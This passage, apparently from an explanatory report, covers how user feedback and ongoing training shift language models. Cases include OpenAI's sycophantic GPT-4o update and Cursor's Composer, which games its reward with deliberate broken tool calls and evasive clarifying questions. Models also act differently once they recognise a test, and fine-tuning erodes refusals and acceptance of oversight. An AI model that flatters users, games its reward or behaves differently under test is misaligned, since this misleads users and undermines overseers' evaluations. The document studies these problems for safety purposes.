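| A/B test | Votes, choices between two replies and patterns of use | Users liked it |

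None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

According to OpenAI employees, the company called the winning candidate HH. Users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success inside the company. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

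The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees' account makes the release look less like an oversight.

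The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it counted thumbs-up votes, which the new training signal had rewarded the model for earning. A good result could come from better answers or from more flattering ones. Daily return had a similar weakness, since people may come back to a chatbot because it solves their problems or because it flatters them.

The test results were also averages, which can improve while a minority of users is treated worse, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A compliment that pleases someone once can irritate or mislead them after a week. In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

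Users liked HH in the test, but critics on X and Reddit attacked it after release. These critics were not a random sample of users, and some were baiting the model into ridiculous answers. OpenAI hasn't said whether the average vote fell after release, so most users may have continued to like it.

### Whether people prefer agreeable answers

OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had already found that human preference data sometimes favoured replies that agreed with the user even when those replies were no more truthful (cited in Naveed and Fain, 2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*).

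*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on people's preference for sycophantic replies. In one, 804 people read about a made-up conflict and then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised the user's behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher than that of non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

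People also choose agreeable chatbots when they can compare them directly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Thumbs-up ratings don't record users' reasons, but in this study the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

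The preference for flattery has limits. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies to personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels from critical to extremely flattering. They rated the quality of neutral or affirmative replies highest, and that of critical or excessively flattering ones lower. This fits the public mockery of HH, but it makes the update harder to explain, because voters who dislike excessive flattery should have discouraged it. One possible explanation is that people judge flattery more leniently when it is about them.

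Naveed and Fain's results suggest that users may penalise candour more than they reward extra flattery. The researchers used system prompts to give OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an "objective" one told to put accuracy first, two sycophantic ones, and one with no special instructions. About 400 people either discussed policy questions with one persona or received its advice on emails they had written. They rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and the sycophantic personas no higher than the one with no special instructions.

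Yet when a user pressed it to accept a wrong answer, the objective persona was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the unmodified model and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic persona. The ratings may partly reflect a stiffer manner, since the researchers had also told it to hold its position when challenged without new evidence. A developer who made an ordinary model more candid in this way could still expect lower approval, even if the model's answers became more accurate.

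### A change of style or of values

The change was partly one of tone, which is how some of OpenAI's testers saw it. Effusive compliments are a matter of style, like the extra exclamation marks in Meta's chatbot. But OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder reports that in one experiment ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes, and encouraging someone to act on a delusion would be harmful in any tone.

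Cheng and colleagues' experiments support this distinction. People who discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who used the other chatbot, and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In the experiment with made-up conflicts, the researchers separately varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, and the effect of endorsement held for both styles.

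The April update is best described as a modest change in values. The updated model tended to please the user at the expense of honesty and the user's interests, on subjects as different as business ideas, moral self-assessment and mental health. The change was modest because the March version already had the same tendency.

The evidence for this judgement is weaker than in the laboratory studies. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and many of the public examples came from people trying to provoke absurd replies. The release changed both the system prompt and the weights, and the new prompt on Sunday fixed much of the problem. But as with the goblins, an instruction can suppress a learned tendency without removing it.

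The update cannot account for all the harm that people associate with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Some of the crises developed over weeks or months, while HH was ChatGPT's default for only a few days. Users had also been sending Altman accounts of strange, intense conversations since March, before the update.

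### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results were good. It also planned to rely more on expert testers' impressions and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback.

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with live users, sycophantic replies were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

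These are OpenAI's own measurements. If the tests used the same kind of scoring as the training, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to avoid only the sycophancy that the scoring detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry that training against obvious sycophancy will eventually teach models a subtler kind, but still describes the reduction as a large improvement for now.

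OpenAI has since widened its tests. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users, which could catch problems that appear only over several messages.

Users still influence the models. Some found GPT-5 cold and protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, so the company restored it for paying customers. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said that these users' preference for the model's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Training for empathy led to sycophancy in Arora and colleagues' experiments, though a model can be warm without being sycophantic.

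Commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean pursuing engagement even if it makes the model more sycophantic. The phrase could also mean filtering votes or giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its account of how it reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI does not say how much weight users' votes still carry.

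## Cursor's coding model, retrained from live use every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has used its customers' reactions to update a model several times a day, whereas OpenAI combined users' votes with other changes in a single release. The model, Composer, is Cursor's own coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for customers. Cursor described the process in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

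### The five-hour loop

Composer is trained mostly on simulated coding tasks designed to resemble customers' projects. Jackson and colleagues say a customer's computer is much easier to simulate than the customer. Training on live use requires simulating neither.

Each cycle begins with the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) that customers are already using. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If it finds no serious decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to customers and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

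Cursor does not train on data from customers who turn on Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. It reserves the right to train on other customers' code, prompts and editor actions, in a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026). Customers who leave Privacy Mode off may not be typical of those who turn it on.

### Why the data should come from the current model

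Cursor first used live training on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25 per cent, so training pushes Tab to make suggestions only when p is above that level.

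The training program works out how to change the weights using a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

Here, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The formula makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a negative reward less likely. The average, E, has to be taken over actions chosen by the current model, so each update makes the earlier data slightly out of date.

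Suppose Tab often suggests needless comments and programmers reject them. One update might make these suggestions rare. Further training on the old rejections would keep penalizing a habit the model had mostly lost, and the old data would not show what the model now did instead. Data from the current model is called on-policy, and collecting it requires giving each new checkpoint to users quickly. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and gather data for the next step.

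Composer's rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder and increase the risk of strengthening a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If programmers otherwise used the editor in the same way, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was fewer unwanted suggestions.

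### The results for Composer

Cursor ran an A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5, among customers using Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Model's edits that stayed in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself and did not publish the number of customers, the starting rates or the margins of error. The gains are small. For example, if 80 per cent of edits stayed in the code before and the change is relative, about 82 per cent would stay now.

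The first two measures probably overlap with the rewards used in training, a weakness they share with the A/B test of OpenAI's April update. A model can also increase the share of its edits that customers keep by attempting only safe ones, and Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether Composer's A/B test came before or after they corrected this.

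### Two habits that escaped a penalty

Composer calls tools to do things like open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

The scoring rule is enough to explain the broken calls, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is p. A real attempt then has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. A broken call gets the example discarded, which counts as 0, so it does better than a real attempt on such a task. Training could make broken calls more likely without rewarding them directly, because it made failed attempts less likely and the probabilities of all possible actions add up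 to one.

Tab's reward for showing nothing works the same way, except that Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing when its confidence was low. To correct Composer, Cursor began including broken calls as negative examples.

The second habit was asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code it changed, so it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept favouring questions however rarely Composer edited anything. Tab's simplified reward, by contrast, favours making a suggestion over staying silent once the chance of acceptance passes 25 per cent.

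Without a correction, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, but they have not published the new reward rule.

Both habits came from the way Cursor turned customers' reactions into rewards, not from what customers wanted, so filtering out hostile users would not have prevented them. They resemble the behaviour of Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, which learned to talk people out of a booking when its tool failed. Composer's case is more realistic because it involved real customers, but it is weak evidence of a change in values because Cursor didn't report whether the model also became more evasive in other situations.

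### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, since the way the company collects data, interprets it or calculates the score can be flawed. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas customers are trying to finish their work and will react badly if it doesn't get done, so each attempt to cheat helps the company find a flaw in its training system.

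Cursor's two examples give this argument little support. Staff found Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions by watching how often it edited code, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention complaints. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, in which customers might have shown their annoyance.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model recovered part of the deleted code in a simulated task from a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simpler problems in simulated training, such as long passages of reasoning left in code comments. The company says it adds rewards to correct such habits when it sees them.

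Live use avoids one weakness of simulations. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. A test that the model can recognise may therefore misrepresent how it treats customers.

Cursor's claim is most convincing for failures that customers notice quickly. A programmer will usually object if the program no longer runs, and Cursor says it typically receives feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. But a missing security check may cause no trouble for months, and until someone finds it, the edit stays in the code and could count as a success. Satisfied customers could therefore accidentally reward insecure code, as Hilel and colleagues' simulated attacker did deliberately.

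Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and customers to return only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think this will make feedback rarer but clearer, because customers will judge a finished result. Longer tasks would also mean more steps that nobody checks, and customers might approve a result without seeing how the agent produced it.

Separate tests can catch some problems that customers miss. Cursor's technical report lists tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests, whether it edits code when it should only answer a question, and how good its code and comments are. The company would need to repeat these tests regularly, since a result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Cursor did not mention retraining from live use when it announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, so it is unclear how much live use has shaped its later models.

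### What users' replies reveal

Cursor can check whether a customer kept an edit, but most chatbot replies leave no such record. Researchers have therefore looked for feedback in what users write next. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They labelled about 110 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request.

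GPT-4o-mini identified only 36 per cent of the messages that contained this feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it selected contained none.

Praise was rare and caused a different problem. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful. Training on praise could therefore weaken a model's tendency to refuse, the same risk that Meta's heart reactions posed. Complaints seem less risky here, because refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

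The researchers then trained small models on the feedback in several ways. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B with feedback from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Further training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and complaints used as votes, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 |
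| A stronger model's new answers, written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| A stronger model's new answers, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on answers that took the complaint into account gave the best result on the easy test and the worst on the hard one, WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow them less closely.

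### Corrections that automated judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that another reason feedback looks unhelpful is that the models used to judge the results overlook real corrections.

The researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. For example, they changed a command that deleted inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. Two models tried to improve each answer, with and without feedback explaining how to fix it. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed by the larger model from 86 to 96 per cent, and the smaller model's share by about 32 percentage points. On 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations, the rate rose from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one.

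The researchers next selected cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to judge which answer was better. For the larger model's answers to real users, the judge chose the corrected one only 34 per cent of the time. Judges were also less accurate on errors that a model could not fix without help. A developer who used such a judge to decide whether an update was an improvement could reject a useful correction because the uncorrected answer had a better style.

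The results for real conversations are less certain because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automated decisions about whether an answer had fixed the problem (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on any of the feedback. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but Liu and colleagues' mixed results are more direct evidence of whether it does.

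Even useful feedback may not suit everyone. An automated check classed only 48 per cent of the real feedback as applicable to all future users who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal needs, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Training a shared model on all of it could lead the model to give vegan recipes to people who had not asked for them.

### Training on the next message

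Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of its earlier reply. Training then uses the difference:

A = log(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

For example, a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets a full sentence and complains. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.5 to 0.1. A is then ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so training makes that word less likely in similar situations. If the user had changed the subject, the probabilities would have stayed much the same and the model would have learned little. The method doesn't need votes or a reward model.

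The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with another model's, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. Its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on randomly chosen conversations instead raised the AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered the mathematics and coding score to 13.4. These tests did not measure honesty or willingness to help with harmful requests, so they could have missed a change in values.

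The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe behaviour just as easily, because the method cannot distinguish benign messages from adversarial ones. They suggest adding principles to the prompt containing the user's message to guide how the model interprets the feedback, but they did not test this.

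Cursor used a similar technique to train Composer 2.5, but with specially constructed hints instead of customers' messages. For example, when the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a list of the available tools and moved the model towards the choice it would have made with that list. Replacing customers' messages with these hints gives outsiders less control over what the model learns. Cursor is also exploring the use of live training to tailor versions of Composer to particular organisations. Far fewer people would supply the feedback for each version, so one person's habits could have a larger effect.

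## How a model changes after it has been tested

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before customers receive it. A model that learned from every user as it worked would keep changing without such tests, so its earlier safety test results would gradually go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. Its weights then change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so six months later people are using a version that nobody has tested.

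### CodeBot's six months

In one scenario, CodeBot becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities after security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. This is plausible, because models learn from what is in their training data, but the Initiative offers no measurements. It would also be a change in CodeBot's abilities, possibly without any change in its values.

CodeBot might also become less willing to refuse. Users often object to refusals by saying that they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. They are happier when CodeBot complies, so training that rewards user satisfaction teaches it to comply more often, including with the few who are lying. Meta's heart reactions and the praise that Liu, Zhang and Choi studied favoured compliance in a similar way, but neither study showed that a deployed model had become less willing to refuse as a result.

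Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully in them than with ordinary users. Cursor has said that Composer sometimes behaves differently in simulations it recognises, but that is not evidence that live use causes the difference. Testing CodeBot continuously could make the problem worse, because it would also learn from the tests.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

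The change with the best experimental support is that models become less likely to refuse harmful requests. This can happen even when the training data have nothing to do with such requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, both sets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst score.

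| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness worked against caution. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate only from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent.

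Newer models have the same weakness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, investigated which harmless examples do the damage. They measured how strongly each example pulls on the weights, using the size of its gradient:

G = ‖∇L(x, y; θ)‖

Here L measures how improbable the answer y to the request x is under the model, and ∇L lists how L would change with each of the weights θ. G is usually large when the answer is very unlike the one the model would have written.

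The researchers fine-tuned models on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, chosen in different ways, and tried before and after to make them comply with harmful requests. With Qwen 2.5-7B, 2.1 per cent of these attacks succeeded before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the rate was 18.4 per cent for the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent for a random selection and 5.8 per cent for examples near the middle.

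The most damaging examples looked harmless. They were mostly tasks with short answers, such as sorting items into categories, where the model would normally have written more. They contained nothing that a filter for harmful content is designed to remove.

Bach and colleagues then trained models on four subjects in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. This is closer to CodeBot's situation, although the data still came from fixed collections, not live users. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages.

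| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Middling gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Filtering by gradient greatly reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Qwen 2.5's best result was still four times its original 2.1 per cent. Choosing the smallest gradients also lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing medium-sized ones. The rates varied widely from stage to stage, especially for Llama, so the averages are only a rough guide.

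### Telling drift from noise

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a small difference between two tests may be due to chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats a safety test like a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading each time it weighs the same object. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, which are much the same as its values.

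The main experiments cover three tendencies: declining power or resources that a task does not require, accepting human oversight, and refusing harmful requests. Kaplan tests each of the first two with 30 questions in six wordings, and the third with 35 single questions. Another model sorts the replies into categories, and the share in the desired category is the aligned rate. Drift is then a simple difference:

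drift = aligned rate of the changed model − aligned rate of the comparison model

To measure the noise, Kaplan put every question to each model twice and compared the two sets of answers. Across 40 versions and settings, the aligned rate on the power and resources questions typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs, although nothing had changed. The statistical test wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40 cases, the expected number at a 5 per cent error rate.

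The noise determines the smallest drift the test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a Qwen model that reasoned before answering and about 11 for a Llama model. A better judge would help little, since the judge accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variation.

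The changes reported in published studies are often far smaller than this. A researcher would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model to tell a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

### What one overall score can miss

In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies before and after fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice. The overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the rate at which the model turned down power and resources fell by about 18 points, and the rate at which it accepted oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

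Averaging explains most of this. If one of seven equally weighted tendencies falls by 18 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only about 2.6 points. Two tendencies fell in Kaplan's run, so chance or small gains elsewhere probably offset some of the drop. CodeBot could keep a good overall score in the same way while becoming much more willing to write malware.

Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments, because a tendency picked for its large change in a small test often changes less in the next one. On the new questions, the model scored 12 points lower on declining power and resources than a version trained on correct medical advice. The training data was about medicine and the questions were not, so this is good evidence that the model's values changed.

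That result came from a model that reasoned before answering. Kaplan also switched the reasoning off and varied the share of harmful answers in the training data. The table shows the drift on the power and resources questions, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
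| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason first | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

A tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing wrong with the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced that model's drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests either that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect. Companies sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its tests with full reasoning and then behave worse in use.

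Training on correct advice left the answers about power and resources roughly unchanged, but it lowered the rate at which models refused harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with the earlier findings on harmless data.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes developers could monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals instead of relying only on behaviour. Kaplan's results give this idea mixed support. Internal readings revealed the change that the model's reasoning kept out of its answers. But correct advice moved Qwen's reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, and Qwen's behaviour on the related questions did not get worse. An alarm based on this reading alone would therefore go off after harmless updates.

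Kaplan also checked whether the models recognised the tests. Two AI judges rated the questions as very test-like, but the models drifted no more or less on the more test-like questions than on the others. This doesn't rule out a model that deliberately hides its behaviour. The study is also a single-author preprint on two small models, and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose.

### Many small changes in a row

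Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has proposed the broader hypothesis that repeatedly modifying a model tends to make it misaligned, even if developers select each change for good test results.

The hypothesis assumes that tests do not measure some tendencies and that changes in those tendencies accumulate. Suppose each update moves an unmeasured tendency by about 1 point in a random direction. After n updates, it will typically be about √n points from where it started, or 10 points after 100 updates. If each update also pushes it 0.2 points in the same direction, that adds a shift of 20 points over the 100 updates. Kaplan's test could not detect any one of these steps, even if it measured the tendency. At one update every five hours, 100 updates would take about three weeks.

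A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Kaplan, gives good evidence that tests leave such gaps. In the study, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat prompts then made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who chose between versions of the model by their chat results could have kept a misaligned one without knowing.

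It is harder to show that unmeasured changes tend towards misalignment, since a random change could also improve a model. One argument is that developers have carefully trained the model to behave well, so a random change is more likely to make its behaviour worse than better. Another explanation is elasticity, which Bach and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Ji and colleagues. Models learn from far more text in pretraining than in safety training, so further training tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour. The most damaging examples in Bach and colleagues' experiments did move models closer to their pretrained versions, but this is only a correlation. Elasticity would also explain a loss of caution better than it would explain new harmful aims.

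The hypothesis may not hold if tendencies are linked, because selecting for good conduct in tests would then also preserve it elsewhere. In OpenAI's experiment with "beneficial traits", training on a few kinds of good behaviour improved others, which suggests such a link. Developers can also change their tests between updates, or start each major version from an earlier copy of the model so that small changes do not build up. A company that trains each version from the last one, as Cursor does, would not get that last protection.

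The experiments do not settle the question, because Bach and colleagues trained their models for only four rounds and did not select versions for good safety results between rounds. A proper experiment would need many rounds with selection, followed by tests that were not used to select versions.

Developers can at least compare each new version with the one that passed the original tests, not only with the version just before it. The Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it is tested again. This would catch slow drift only in the tendencies that developers measure.

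### Drift within a conversation

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions on which they had disagreed. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. The researchers also measured actions by giving the models a choice of tools that implied one position or the other. Both models changed their choices in about 40 per cent of cases.

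Reading had a smaller effect. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 per cent of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had asked the same questions twice with no reading in between. Kaplan's repeated tests measure this kind of noise.

A model's behavior also depends on the subject of the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates their usual assistant manner from the other characters they can play. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three open models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature. Models that had moved further were more likely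 to answer a harmful request (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

The user's latest message predicted the model's position on this scale much better than it predicted how far the model moved from its previous position, so the drift did not simply build up with each turn. If the user returned to practical questions, the model might therefore move back without a reset.

A coding session can also change a model's manner. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents. They copied one session at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions in the copies, such as which programming language they liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. After the real session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model would name Python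 as its favourite instead of explaining that it had no preferences.

Ding and colleagues got different results from Lu and colleagues partly because they used much longer sessions and measured something else. Naming a favourite language is a change of manner and is weak evidence about a model's values. The change also appeared early and did not grow steadily with the length of the session.

Coding agents shorten old context when it becomes too long, but this did not reliably restore the models' usual manner. Ding and colleagues found that inserting a short reminder of the assistant's role restored it in nearly all the models where they tried it. Tests with control messages suggested that the interruption itself caused some of the effect.

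### What stored memory carries over

Starting a new conversation normally removes these effects, unless the product has stored something from the old one. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that use stored memories with models that receive the earlier chat itself. The models with memory were more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember, possibly because a short note can keep a user's belief but leave out the discussion that cast doubt on it.

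In *PersistBench* (2026), five models answered 200 questions with and without stored memories. Switching memory off made the answers substantially less sycophantic, but about 30 per cent still failed. The judge could see the memories even when the model could not, so it may have counted some answers as flattery when they agreed with the memories only by chance.

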